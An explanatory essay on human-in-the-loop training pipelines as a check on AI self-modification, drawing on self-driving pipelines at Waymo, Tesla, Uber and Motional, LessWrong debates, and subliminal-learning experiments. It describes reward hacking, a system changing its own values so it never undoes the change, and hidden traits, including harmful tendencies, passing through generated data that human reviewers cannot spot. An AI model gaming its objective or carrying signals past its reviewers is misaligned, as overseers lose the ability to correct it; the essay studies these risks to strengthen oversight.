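# Human-in-the-loop training pipelines as a check on AI self-modification

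## What self-modification means and where people control it

An AI system modifies itself when it makes a lasting change to its own behaviour, either by altering its weights, code, memory or objective, or by controlling the process that alters them. Most AI systems in use never change their own weights. Their developers collect data, train a new version on other computers, test it, and release it if the responsible people approve. A human-in-the-loop training pipeline is a sequence of this kind in which people carry out or authorise some of the steps. How well it checks self-modification depends on which steps those are and what people can see and refuse at each one.

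The systems in question are mostly neural networks, mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a steering angle. What a network does with a given input depends on its weights, a list of adjustable numbers that can run to billions. Training sets the weights. In the usual method, gradient descent, a program runs the network on a batch of data, scores the output with a formula that the developers chose (the objective, or loss), works out which way to nudge each weight to improve the score, and nudges it. One step looks like this:

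w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old, D)

Here w stands for the weights, D for the data, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. A training run repeats the step many times. Inference is the use of the trained network to produce an output from an input, without changing w. Deployment means putting a trained network into use.

### One car, during a trip and between releases

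A driverless taxi uses cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to estimate where other road users are, predict where they will go and pick a path. Waymo (2026), the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes a system that turns sensor data into driving decisions in real time, with an independent onboard layer added to keep the whole from becoming one opaque network. When a cyclist swerves, the system updates its estimate of the cyclist's position and changes the planned path. This is inference, in which new inputs pass through the same weights. The estimates do not carry over to the next trip, and the same scene tomorrow would produce the same decision, apart from some randomness in the computation.

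Between releases, an operator can update the information that the driving software reads. A new map may show roadworks, and a new route restriction may keep the fleet off a flooded street. A new calibration corrects the figures that relate each sensor's measurements to its position on the car. Any of these can change what the cars do, sometimes a lot, even though the weights stay the same. But an engineer can read a map entry or a list of closed streets and foresee most of its effect, which nobody can do with a single weight.

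The weights do not change until the next release. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company first trains large "teacher" models, then transfers their abilities to smaller "student" models that run fast enough for the car's own computer, a technique called distillation. This is offline training, which uses stored data to produce a new version away from the system in use, while the running version stays the same. Waymo (2024) wrote that its models "can learn and improve" with every mile its vehicles drive. The teacher-and-student account suggests that the miles supply experience for later training elsewhere, rather than that the models learn inside the car.

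A fixed version is a model whose weights do not change between testing and the next release. A candidate is a newly trained model that still awaits approval, and the release gate consists of the tests and the decision that it must pass before it is used on the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes running a particular "candidate release software" version through simulated scenarios and comparing the results with acceptance criteria. This procedure makes sense only if the candidate's weights stay fixed, because the results describe only the weights that were tested. If the weights kept changing afterwards, the system on the road would gradually diverge from the one in the test report, a process known as drift.

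### Degrees of self-modification

Asking who makes each of five decisions is more useful than asking whether a system modifies itself. The decisions are which data go into training, when training starts, what objective it serves, whether the result is good enough, and whether to install it. Two arrangements lie between the driverless car and a system that runs its own training. In automated retraining, offline training and release run on a schedule or a trigger, and no person approves each update. In deployment-time learning, also called online learning, a model's weights change from its own experience while it is in use.

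| Decision | Offline training with human approval | Automated retraining | Deployment-time learning | System in charge of its own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the data | People, from stored records | Rules that people wrote earlier | Whatever the system meets in use | The system |
| Starting the training | People | A schedule or trigger | Each new experience, or batch of them | The system |
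| Setting the objective | People | People | People | People at first, later perhaps the system |
| Judging the result | People, with test results | Automatic tests | Often nobody, before the change takes effect | The system |
| Installing it | People | Release software | No separate step | The system |

These are typical cases, and real systems mix them. Even in the first column, people's control is incomplete. A car that avoids a difficult junction brings back few recordings of it, so its successor has little to learn from there. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's behaviour shapes the data used to train its successor, and it exists whether or not anyone intended it. A model can also score well on its objective in a way nobody wanted, which is called reward hacking. For example, a network that loses points for hard braking may learn to brake too gently.

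Commenters on LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on AI safety appeared, argued over where self-modification begins under *Another take on agent foundations* (2018), a post by the pseudonymous writer zhukeepa. One held that unilateral modification is already standard practice, and asked what checks anyone puts on gradient descent as it changes a network's parameters. Another replied that gradient descent is not self-modification, but might become so if a system learned a policy for when to run gradient descent on itself and which data to use. The second commenter said the same of meta-learning, in which a network learns how to pick up new tasks, because there too the system chooses neither the data nor what the training acts on. This commenter is almost certainly Rohin Shah, since the commenter's opening remarks appear nearly word for word as the author's own opinion in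 Shah's *Alignment Newsletter #13* (2018).

Shah's distinction fits the formula above, since nothing in w determines D or when the next step happens. It is stricter than the definition at the start of this section, which says that a system that learns in use already modifies itself to some degree, even if it never chooses what it learns from. But the distinction doesn't settle the question that prompted Shah's answer. Whoever starts a training run, no person reviews the individual updates, and there would be no point in trying. People control the start and end of the run, by choosing the data and objective beforehand and testing the result.

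That approach relies heavily on testing, and the thread went on to discuss what happens when a system does its own testing. Shah thought it was generally fine to make a change without a formal proof and evaluate it afterwards, because a bad change would most likely degrade performance, and a competent system would notice and undo it. He granted that this fails if the change drastically alters behaviour. In the thread he added that a careful system could first try the modification on a copy of itself and see how the copy did on a set of problems. His opponent brought up Eurisko, an early AI program that could rewrite its own rules and at least once crippled itself so badly that its programmer had to notice the problem and restart it.

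A subtler worry also came up there. A system might make a change that it believes will affect only its actions, when the change also affects the values by which it will judge later changes. The altered system would then see no reason to undo it. Shah replied that such examples make the AI much less intelligent than a human, who would experiment before committing to anything. That may be right, but skill at testing does not obviously help when the change has altered the tester's own standard of success. Someone outside the system, whose standard the update cannot change, does not have this problem, though they have others.

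### Worley's argument for open-loop AI

Gordon Seidoh Worley (2024) based a policy proposal on a similar idea in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*. He took his terms from control theory, the engineering of systems that steer towards a target. A system is open-loop if its inputs do not depend on its outputs, and closed-loop if its outputs come back as inputs.

Worley argues that an open-loop system may be designed or trained to carry out a plan very well, but it cannot revise the plan in light of the results. His example is a machine that makes paperclips. If output falls, an open-loop machine carries on as before, while a closed-loop machine with suitable circuits can detect the drop and adjust. The open-loop machine therefore needs another system to improve it. That system can be a person, who can apply judgement about what matters each time they improve the machine. Worley concludes that open-loop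 AI is less likely to threaten human existence, and that governments should restrict AI that can modify its behaviour without going through a training process with a human in the loop. He has in mind a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, especially AI used to improve itself or to train other AI.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "some other system" to a person. Open-loop design guarantees that the improvement comes from outside the machine, but an automatic retraining program is also outside the machine. Giving people a chance to judge a change also doesn't ensure that they exercise judgement. A reviewer with ten minutes and one summary score is in the loop, but that review shouldn't reassure anyone.

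The definition also covers more than the proposal needs. A driverless car checks its position in the lane and corrects its steering many times a minute, so it is already closed-loop by Worley's opening definition. Jordan Reynolds, in a comment on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, listed self-driving cars among such systems, along with unmanned aircraft and advanced heating controls. But the proposal is about the loop that runs from results back to weights, which in the car's case passes through the developer. Another comment on the post proposed narrowing the definition to require that an evaluation of the output, measured against some objective, return to the system as input. A language model would then count if it scored its past performance and acted on the score, but not if it only read its own earlier text as it wrote. This version is closer to the danger Worley describes, although it would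 still include the car's steering.

One of Worley's five objections to his own proposal is that no system is truly open-loop, because nothing in the physical world is perfectly isolated from its own effects. He answers that engineers can get close enough by making a system ignore weak and unexpected signals. That seems adequate for the machine itself, but less so for a fleet whose recordings train the next version, because the developer deliberately collects those signals.

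He also points out that two or more open-loop systems can combine into a closed one, which may be the most serious of the five points for training pipelines. A fleet that only records and a program that only trains do not improve themselves. If they are connected and the program can install what it produces, the combined system improves itself with nobody present, even though an inspector could examine each half and find it open-loop. One commenter sketched a chatbot pipeline along these lines that breaks the model's answers into factual claims, checks them against trusted sources or by running code, and updates the model with the results. The pipeline could also screen the text used to train the next model, dropping or downweighting anything it flagged as incorrect. The commenter himself noted that if the checking stage accepts a falsehood even once, it will become entrenched in the next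 model, which cannot unlearn it because the screen has already removed the text that would correct it.

A system may look open-loop at one level and be closed-loop at another, as when a language model with frozen weights changes its behaviour through stored memory. A closed-loop system may also be mistaken for an open-loop one until it has optimised too far for anyone to control. Both points count against a rule that relies on inspecting the product alone, because an inspector would have to trace where the system's results go. Worley's remaining objection is that people will keep improving open-loop systems and may still build something dangerous, even with a human in the loop throughout. Separating a system from its training does not prevent bad human judgement.

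Worley agreed, when asked, that a language model with no memory and a short context is in a sense open-loop. He added that control theory treats open and closed as a binary, but some systems take in and use more feedback than others. He suggested that a policy of minimising the feedback an AI may respond to would make it marginally safer. Treating feedback as a matter of degree fits the five decisions in the table better than the binary does.

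A blunter commenter called the proposal a non-starter because it gains safety by crippling capability. Worley replied that most AI safety policies work that way, and that he was offering a measure governments might use to deliberately reduce capabilities for a marginal gain in safety. He was not claiming to know how to build safe AI. The dispute is therefore about how much capability to give up, and the loss varies by system. A taxi fleet that learns only through releases gets its improvements later, which its operator can probably accept, but a controller for a chemical process whose behaviour shifts from hour to hour would lose much of its usefulness.

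Reynolds wrote that most advanced process manufacturing has used some form of closed-loop AI control since the mid-1990s, often with neural networks that estimate the state of the plant. Engineers let the controller adapt, but set upper and lower limits on how fast, in which direction and how far it may move each variable. He argued that rules about humans in the loop should start from that experience. It is a good point, and it shows that a closed-loop system can still be constrained. It is less clear how far this applies to learning. An engineer knows what a valve that is 60 per cent open will do, but a cap on how far each weight may move gives no comparable assurance, since small changes across many weights can add up to a large change in behaviour. Limits on what the system may do, such as a maximum speed, carry over better because they hold however the weights change.

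Worley guessed that his moratorium "perhaps makes us 20% safer". He introduced the figure as what he would say if he had to name a number, and gave no model, data or baseline for it.

### Three jobs for the human in the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" covers at least three jobs, and a person may do only one of them.

Some people supply or label data, for example by driving the recording cars or marking pedestrians in stored images. Their work influences what the next candidate learns, but they may never see the candidate, and supplying or labeling data doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

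Other people approve updates, and theirs is the only one of the three jobs with a veto over new weights. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) sets out a release process for experimental vehicles in which a release authority makes its decision based partly on extensive documentation of tests and safety measures. It also quotes Waymo's statement that each software change goes through "a rigorous release process" with simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads.

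The third job is to help during operation. A safety driver may take the wheel, or, in remote assistance, a person elsewhere may advise a driverless car that has stopped in front of something it cannot resolve. Such help can rescue a trip, or spoil it if the adviser misreads the scene, but it doesn't change the weights. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* found that the earlier literature on public demonstrations covered this kind of human control well but barely applied to the paper's own problem, because none of it proposed a systematic process for deciding on a release.

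Worley conflates two of the jobs in his post. To show the value of human judgement, he compares a nuclear "dead hand", which launches automatically, with a response system in which a person makes the final decision to launch. That person approves an action, but his proposal needs someone to approve changes to the system. A system can have either safeguard without the other. A weapon could require human permission for every launch while its targeting model retrained itself each night, and a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel even though people have approved every version of its software.

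The same action can also both help a car and label training data. When a remote assistant tells a stopped car to pass a parked lorry on the left, they help with one trip. If the developer saves that answer as a training example, the assistant has also labelled data, perhaps without knowing it, but still has no say in whether the model trained on it is released.

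## Collecting the data and training offline

Suppose a driverless car brakes late for a pedestrian in a feathered costume who has stepped out between two parked vans, but nobody is hurt. The incident can change how later versions drive only if the recording leaves the car, a person or program selects it from many hours of routine driving, and it enters training with a correct label. When Uber and the robotaxi company Motional first described these steps, people still did much of the work. Waymo, Tesla and the driving-technology supplier Mobileye have since described similar sequences in which software does most of it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, so it is more informative about how a pipeline is meant to run than about how often it fails.

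### Getting the event off the car

Uber (2020) described how its Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing self-driving cars at the time, collected data. The cars recorded camera, lidar and radar data along with their own location, speed and heading, and the group moved the recordings to its servers. Developers with a test fleet can mostly wait until after this transfer to choose which data to use.

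A carmaker with a large customer fleet has to select data earlier, in the car itself. EVBase's *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools* reports, from a talk by Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, that the company's cars generate 500 years of driving data a day and that "smart data triggers" pick out rare cases. *Tesla FSD Production Deployment*, an unofficial compilation and a weaker source, lists several such triggers for Full Self-Driving (FSD), the Tesla system that drives while a person supervises. A car may upload a clip when the driver takes over, when the system starts a manoeuvre and cancels it, after a crash or near miss, or when the scene matches something engineers are looking for. People write the triggers, but software in the car applies them, so nobody sees the data it doesn't select.

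A trigger catches only what the car or its driver noticed. Late braking for the pedestrian might well set one off, but if the car had driven past without detecting anyone, nothing might have done so. Data from severe crashes can also go missing. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter about Tesla's crash data that the automated reporting pipeline receives nothing when a crash destroys the equipment that transmits the car's data. The letter is about public safety statistics, but engineers also can't train on the missing recording unless they recover it from the wreck.

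### Choosing what to learn from

A trained network learns very little from most driving. Laura Major, Motional's chief executive, said that less than 1% of the data her fleet collects is helpful, as Tech Brew (2026) reported. Elon Musk put the useful share for FSD at one mile in 10,000, according to Teslarati's *Very little of Tesla FSD distance driven is actually useful for training*. The figures measure different things, so I would not compare them, but either one means that whoever selects the training data controls most of what the next model learns.

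Motional at first relied on developers to describe the events they wanted to find. According to an early Motional post on its training system, a developer writes a database query that combines attributes, such as a pedestrian who is jaywalking close to the car and whose path the software predicted badly. The query can then run whenever the fleet is collecting data. A person decides what kind of event matters and software finds the instances, and anyone who doubts the person's choice can read the query.

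Active learning gives a network more of the choice over which data to label. Shapiro's *What Is Active Learning?* describes how the chipmaker Nvidia used the method. A trained network goes through unlabelled recordings and flags the frames it has trouble recognising, then people label those frames and add them to the training set. In Nvidia's own tests, frames selected this way improved precision over the starting point by 3 times as much for pedestrians, and 4.4 times as much for bicycles, as frames that people had picked. Those ratios do not show how large either gain was.

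Wang (2024), in *Technically Speaking*, went further. Wang, an engineer at Motional, argued that hand-written filters and weights are hard to maintain as a car's abilities grow, and that nobody can easily tell whether a given filter helps the model or sets it back elsewhere. Wang's alternative scores every example by its reducible holdout loss:

score(x, y) = L(w_now; x, y) − L(w_ref; x, y)

Here x is a recorded scene, y its label, w_now the weights of the model in training, and w_ref the weights of a reference model trained on separate data. An example scores low if the model has already learned it, because both losses are small, or if it is mislabelled or hopelessly unclear, because both losses are large. Examples score high when the reference model handles them well and the current model doesn't. In Wang's design, the model trains for one pass on the highest-scoring 10%, software rescores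 the whole collection with the updated weights, and the next pass uses the new top 10%.

In Wang's design, the current weights help determine the next batch, which blurs Shah's distinction between gradient descent and self-modification, although people still wrote the scoring rule. The choice of examples is also much harder to inspect. An engineer can read a query for half-hidden pedestrians but can't tell from a high score why an example was chosen. The score also depends on the label, so if the label omits the same pedestrian that the model missed, the loss is small and the scoring rule never selects the example.

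Mobileye has also automated the search for weaknesses. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) presents Meteor, a system designed to find failures in recorded driving, propose an explanation, search for similar scenes to test it, and extract training examples if the explanation holds. One explanation was that the model gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. A companion program, Genario, then generates synthetic scenes with the obstacle in other shapes, places and weather. Mobileye's engineers chose in advance to have Meteor look for recurring failures and ignore combinations so rare that they are essentially unrepeatable. Meteor could pursue or ignore the case of the feathered pedestrian, depending on whether it classes the case as a strange costume or as a person half hidden by a van.

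### Who supplies the right answer

At Uber, a labelling team typically marked each road user's location, shape and type by hand. This takes a lot of work. Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2021) reports that nuScenes, a public dataset the company released in 2018, contains 1.4 million hand-marked objects in five hours of driving, or about 280,000 per hour. The planned successor to nuScenes, nuPlan, was to hold 1,800 hours of driving labelled entirely by software.

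The software can do this because it processes recordings after the drive. The network in the car has milliseconds to classify a shape as a person, but a labelling network in a data centre can be larger, run for longer and use later frames of the recording. If a pedestrian disappears behind a van and reappears two seconds later, the labelling network can infer where they were in between. Motional wrote that these labels approached human accuracy and cut the time needed to annotate new data from weeks to hours.

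In Motional's earlier post, people had a role in one part of this work. When the car predicted a pedestrian's path badly, software made the label, which is reasonable since the recording shows where the pedestrian went. When the car failed to detect someone, the scene went to human annotators. By November 2021, Motional was also describing the use of the labelling network for missed detections, with its output becoming training data wherever it disagreed with the network in the car. This method can't identify scenes where both networks missed the pedestrian, because there is no disagreement between them.

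Tesla can use its customers as labellers without asking them to label anything. In shadow mode, the driving model runs while a person drives, but it doesn't control the steering or brakes. The software compares what the model would have done with what the driver did, and treats any difference as a possible training example. This costs little, but it assumes the driver was right. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence for a European approval, describes a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", so Tesla needs some way to separate good driving from the rest. Shadow mode also can't show how the model's choice would have turned out, because the recording shows only what happened after the driver's action.

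More recently, Tesla has asked drivers for explicit labels. Drivers who have just taken over are invited to select a reason on the screen, according to the notes for its June 2026 release, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026). The sensors can't record this reason, which might be danger, impatience or a missed turning.

Human judgement remains valuable where there is no single correct path. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a Waymo dataset of rare driving situations for which people rated possible trajectories. A model scores well if its path is close to one the raters preferred, rather than to the path the recorded car took. The ratings cover the validation and test portions, so the raters helped set the standard for judging models.

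### Splitting the data, training and keeping records

After labelling, engineers must keep some recordings out of training. Uber put 75% of its driving logs into training, 15% into testing and 10% into validation, the set used to check progress during training. Keeping each log whole matters because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If one frame of the feathered pedestrian went into training and the next into the test set, the model could pass by memorising the scene. Rare events leave few recordings for testing. With only 20 recordings of costumed pedestrians, the same proportions would leave 15 for training, 3 for testing and 2 for validation, and three test cases would be weak evidence that the model handles such pedestrians reliably.

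Uber's engineers also used queries to count each type of label, compared the totals with earlier datasets, and analyzed any sharp rise further. This check can show that the number of bicycle labels has doubled, but not whether their outlines are correct.

During training, Uber's software divided the data among many processors, each of which calculated weight changes from its own share, and then averaged the results. Engineers watched charts to see whether training was going as expected. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, people also have to set the rewards beforehand. In its notes for FSD v14.3, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, Tesla attributed better handling of small animals to harder training examples and added rewards for "better proactive safety". Someone at Tesla had to turn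 that phrase into a numerical reward for the network to learn from.

The finished candidate is of limited use for diagnosis unless engineers know what went into it. Uber built a system called VerCD to track this. For each dataset, it recorded which sensor logs went into training, testing and validation, and the exact version of the code that extracted them. For each model, it recorded the dataset version, the training code and the configuration files. VerCD required every such input to have a version number and to stay unchanged afterwards, so that an engineer could repeat the run. The records had to cover a long chain of dependencies, because the planning model used the output of the prediction model, which used the output of the detection model. Including data and code, the chain sometimes reached at least 15 levels.

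If a later version starts braking late for pedestrians, an engineer can use these records to compare its training inputs with those of the last good version, then retrain with one change at a time to find the cause. When a labelling network produces the labels, the records also have to include that network's version, or they won't show the cause of errors it introduces.

VerCD also shows that automation reached the start of training early. By 2020 it was running daily and weekly training jobs for Uber's main detection and prediction models, which cut the time to find and fix certain bugs to a few days. An engineer still promoted a model to production status, but the automatic validation before promotion checked such things as whether the build had succeeded and whether its inputs had fixed versions. Separate tests checked whether the car drove well. Even before software took over much of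 the labelling, Uber's engineers wrote that manual handling of the workflow was becoming "increasingly infeasible".

### Waymo's inner and outer loops

In December 2025, Waymo described two training loops built around three kinds of model: a Driver, a Simulator that creates virtual traffic, and a Critic that evaluates driving quality.

The inner loop runs entirely in simulation. The Driver acts, the simulated traffic reacts, and the Driver receives rewards or penalties, so no recorded human action has to serve as the right answer. The outer loop starts on the road. The Critic flags poor driving in recordings from driverless trips, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. In the Las Vegas case, the new example might show the car slowing before it reached the gap between the vans. The retrained Driver then goes through simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fault is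 gone, and then through the company's safety approval.

Waymo's pipeline differs most from Uber's in labelling. Uber's labellers marked what was in the scene, whereas Waymo's outer loop also generates an answer to what the car should have done. The same software that found the fault checks that answer. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of people driving, but it says its driverless miles now far exceed its manual ones.

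There is a practical case for automating data review. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a Critic that examines millions of road miles every week, and tens of billions in simulation. At an average of 25 miles an hour, watching just two million miles would take 80,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 2,000 people. Software also categorises the selected data, while human engineers concentrate on the hardest cases. Tsui (2026) writes in *ML at Waymo* that one of the company's aims is to shorten the path from new driving data to trained model, and having a person review examples one by one would slow that process.

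Waymo argues that without a robust Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But the Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from one foundation model, a large general model that Waymo adapts to each task. If that model represents a person in a feathered costume poorly, the Driver may fail to slow, the Simulator may rarely generate such a person, and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Adapting the model to different tasks gives the three some independence, though it is hard to know how much. Waymo also uses explicit representations of objects and roads, which let software check some results directly, and it takes in complaints from riders and local communities. The complaints may be the more valuable safeguard against shared errors, because the people who make them don't rely on the foundation model to see what happened.

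People at Waymo still decide which behaviours the Critic should catch and how to handle difficult cases. Other companies seem to be moving human work in the same direction. In the job advertisement *Vice President, AI Data*, the British self-driving company Wayve seeks someone to define how it collects, buys and generates data, and to develop "model-driven data selection". That person would have great influence over what Wayve's models learn, but might never label a frame.

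### How the running model shapes its successor

Tesla's figures show that the model in use affects the data its cars collect. In North America in 2025, highways accounted for 63% of miles driven with FSD on Tesla's newer hardware, compared with 46% of manual miles in Teslas with active safety features. Small local streets made up 4% of the FSD miles and 11% of the manual ones. Tesla acknowledges that drivers choose when to engage the system, and that traffic, weather and time of day may affect their choice. Tesla can still record people driving on local streets, but it has proportionately less evidence of how FSD behaves there.

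A release can shift this balance. Highways accounted for 68% of FSD miles in 2024. That share later fell, which Tesla attributes to version 13, released at the end of that year. If Tesla is right, one version changed where customers used the system, and therefore what driving data was available to train the next. In a driverless taxi the effect can be more fine-grained, because the model's choice of speed and lane determines which situations follow.

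Training on the model's own driving can provide examples that recordings of careful human drivers lack. A careful driver seldom ends up too close to a parked van, so those recordings contain few examples of getting out of that position. A model that makes the mistake supplies them, but its recorded action may be what training should correct, and another model increasingly supplies the correction. Later versions then learn from the situations earlier versions encountered, the problems the Critic flagged and the improvements the generator proposed.

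### What a reviewer may miss in generated data

People can inspect a sample of the generated examples, but an experiment on language models suggests that this safeguard could fail even if every example looks harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues, first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026) reports that a "teacher" model could pass a trait to a "student" model through data with no apparent connection to that trait. The paper calls this effect subliminal learning.

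Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on models with public weights in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers. They then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never saw the instruction. They gave the student each of 50 prompts 100 times and counted how often it named the animal.

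When the trait was wolves, the small model Qwen2.5-7B named the animal in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers in the strongest result under Qwen's standard system prompt. A person could have read all 10,000 number sequences without finding any mention of wolves.

The effect depended heavily on how the student was trained. The experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction:

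W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is an original table of weights, and B and A are two much thinner tables whose product is the correction. Their shared narrow dimension, r, is called the rank, and α sets the correction's strength. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, rank 8 means learning 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Transfer of the wolf preference peaked at rank 32 and had nearly disappeared by rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, subliminal learning disappeared. The dolphin preference did not transfer at any rank, and another model, Llama 3.1, also showed no effect at any rank.

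They therefore call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA and an unstable channel for passing on behaviour. That description fits their own results, but is less certain to fit the original ones. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them. The original study also went beyond animals. According to a Japanese notice from Nature Asia, students of a misaligned teacher (one with harmful tendencies) produced harmful answers even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

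That condition matters for driving because Waymo's models share a foundation, though sharing one doesn't show that a hidden trait has passed between them. These experiments used language models and mostly simple preferences, and a company that trains all of a model's weights may avoid the effect. But inspecting generated examples can't rule it out, so a developer gains more from recording which base model produced the data, and from using a different one where the cost allows. A technical filter may also help. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed the effect by excluding from training the points where teacher and student would have predicted different tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model handles. Finding those points requires running both models, so a person can't do it by reading the data.

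The other option is to test the student, but the test conditions must match the conditions in which it will be used. The Qwen student that named wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the opening instruction it had seen in training. Someone who tested it only without that instruction would have thought it almost normal.

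## Testing and approving a fixed version

Test results apply only to the version tested, so engineers freeze a candidate before testing it. They have to freeze more than the weights, because the Qwen student behaved differently without its opening instruction even though its weights were the same in every test.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes how the company approves a release. Waymo reviews a "configuration", which is a specific combination of hardware, software, vehicle and use, such as ride-hailing. The same weights with a different set of cameras would be a new configuration. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), any new version needs a new decision, even if only the software has changed. Waymo's more recent summary,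 *Safe to Deploy*, mentions only "safety-relevant software updates", so someone must first decide which updates those are.

Testing also takes time. Waymo allows several weeks for its collision-avoidance tests alone. If the model kept learning during the tests, the early results would be out of date by the time testing finished.

Even frozen software can give different results from one run to the next, because its parts can exchange messages in a slightly different order. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* reports that engineers ran the whole evaluation about ten times on the same software. In 95% of comparisons, the collision score for a group of scenarios changed by no more than 1.5% of the group's size, and the serious-injury score by no more than 0.6%. A larger difference between two releases is therefore probably due to the new software.

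Waymo also keeps the list of test scenarios stable so that it can compare one release with the next. Picking new scenarios where each candidate seemed likely to fail would uncover more unexpected problems, but candidates would no longer face the same test. However, a stable list lets developers run the same scenarios on individual changes before a candidate exists. If they keep adjusting the software until it passes, a good score becomes weaker evidence about situations that are not on the list.

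### Waymo's twelve criteria

A candidate must meet the standard of "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how both industry standards and American vehicle law define safety. Favarò and colleagues divide this standard into twelve criteria. The table groups the criteria by their main source of evidence, although several draw on more than one.

| Main evidence | Criterion | What reviewers examine |
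|---|---|---|
| Engineering analysis | System safety | Possible causes of harm, including faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Engineering analysis | Cybersecurity | How an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Engineering analysis | Verification and validation | Whether the system has passed the test attached to each written requirement |
| Scenario tests | Collision avoidance testing | Crashes and injuries in simulated emergencies, compared with a model human driver |
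| Scenario tests | High-severity assessment | Behaviour where serious injury is likely, and how often new situations of this kind turn up |
| Predicted rates | Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Predicted rates | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Predicted rates | Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and how often the car breaks or follows priority rules |
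| Combined review | Vulnerable road users | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, from all the criteria |
| Tracking of problems | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Tracking of problems | Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and progress in closing them |
| Field monitoring | Field safety | New hazards in daily service, and whether to suspend all or part of it |

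Engineering analysis can deal with a hazard before anyone has recorded an example, but only if somebody has thought of it. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) mentions a rule that limits speed where something blocks the car's view. Such a rule would help protect the pedestrian between the vans, whatever they were wearing.

Before staff can test whether the software follows road rules, they have to identify each rule that applies, decide what it requires of a driverless car, and write that requirement as a pass-or-fail test. If they misread a rule or leave out a case, the candidate version can pass every test and still break the law. This criterion is the most relevant to Waymo's school-bus recall.

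Some criteria measure whether staff have finished a task rather than how well the car drives. The software bug criterion is met when every relevant bug has received an "appropriate disposition", which may not mean a repair. Under risk management, any risk that remains above "very low" after mitigation becomes an escalated issue with a deadline. Reviewers check that someone has approved each issue and that staff are meeting the deadlines. So it seems Waymo can release a version while some of these issues are still open.

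### Emergencies and the reference driver

Collision avoidance testing simulates emergencies that someone else causes, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The candidate must do at least as well as a simulated human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". No real person drives like NIEON all the time, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road. When Waymo's researchers substituted NIEON for the responding driver in reconstructions of fatal crashes, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk.

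NIEON's reaction time depends on how quickly the surprise unfolds:

reaction time = a + b × (duration of the surprising event, from its first sign to its end)

The researchers fitted this line to recordings of drivers who were watching the road. Drivers react faster to a car that cuts in abruptly than to one that drifts across. Waymo adjusts the difficulty of the test by changing the parameter *a*. It uses a smaller value, which makes the reference driver react faster, for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

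Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it tested a candidate version of its driving software in more than 13,000 scenarios, divided into 35 groups. To pass, the candidate had to do at least as well as NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, in every group, on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. It passed. Scoring each group separately stops an improvement with cyclists from hiding a decline with lorries. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they happen, so the result is not a crash rate.

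The pedestrian in the feathered costume would probably not be in this set. Its core scenarios include people emerging from behind parked cars, but testing every possible appearance could make the set hundreds or thousands of times larger. Waymo instead checks separately whether the car can recognise various kinds of road user. Reviewers then combine the finding that the car detects many kinds of people with the finding that it brakes in time for those it detects. Both checks might miss the problem if a costume delays detection by half a second, because the car could pass the recognition test and still have too little time to brake.

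### Who recommends and who decides

Each evaluation method has a specialist who runs it, proposes its targets and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides. In 2020, according to Webb and colleagues, the board consisted of executives from Waymo's safety, engineering and product teams.

The board approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax them after seeing the results. But the paper gives no numerical targets, so an outsider cannot tell how strict they were or how narrowly a candidate met them. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must agree on what to measure before they can agree on minimum values. That is a fair reason not to propose a common standard yet, but a weaker reason to keep Waymo's own targets private. Webb and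 colleagues say outright that the scenarios and metrics in the collision-avoidance tests are proprietary.

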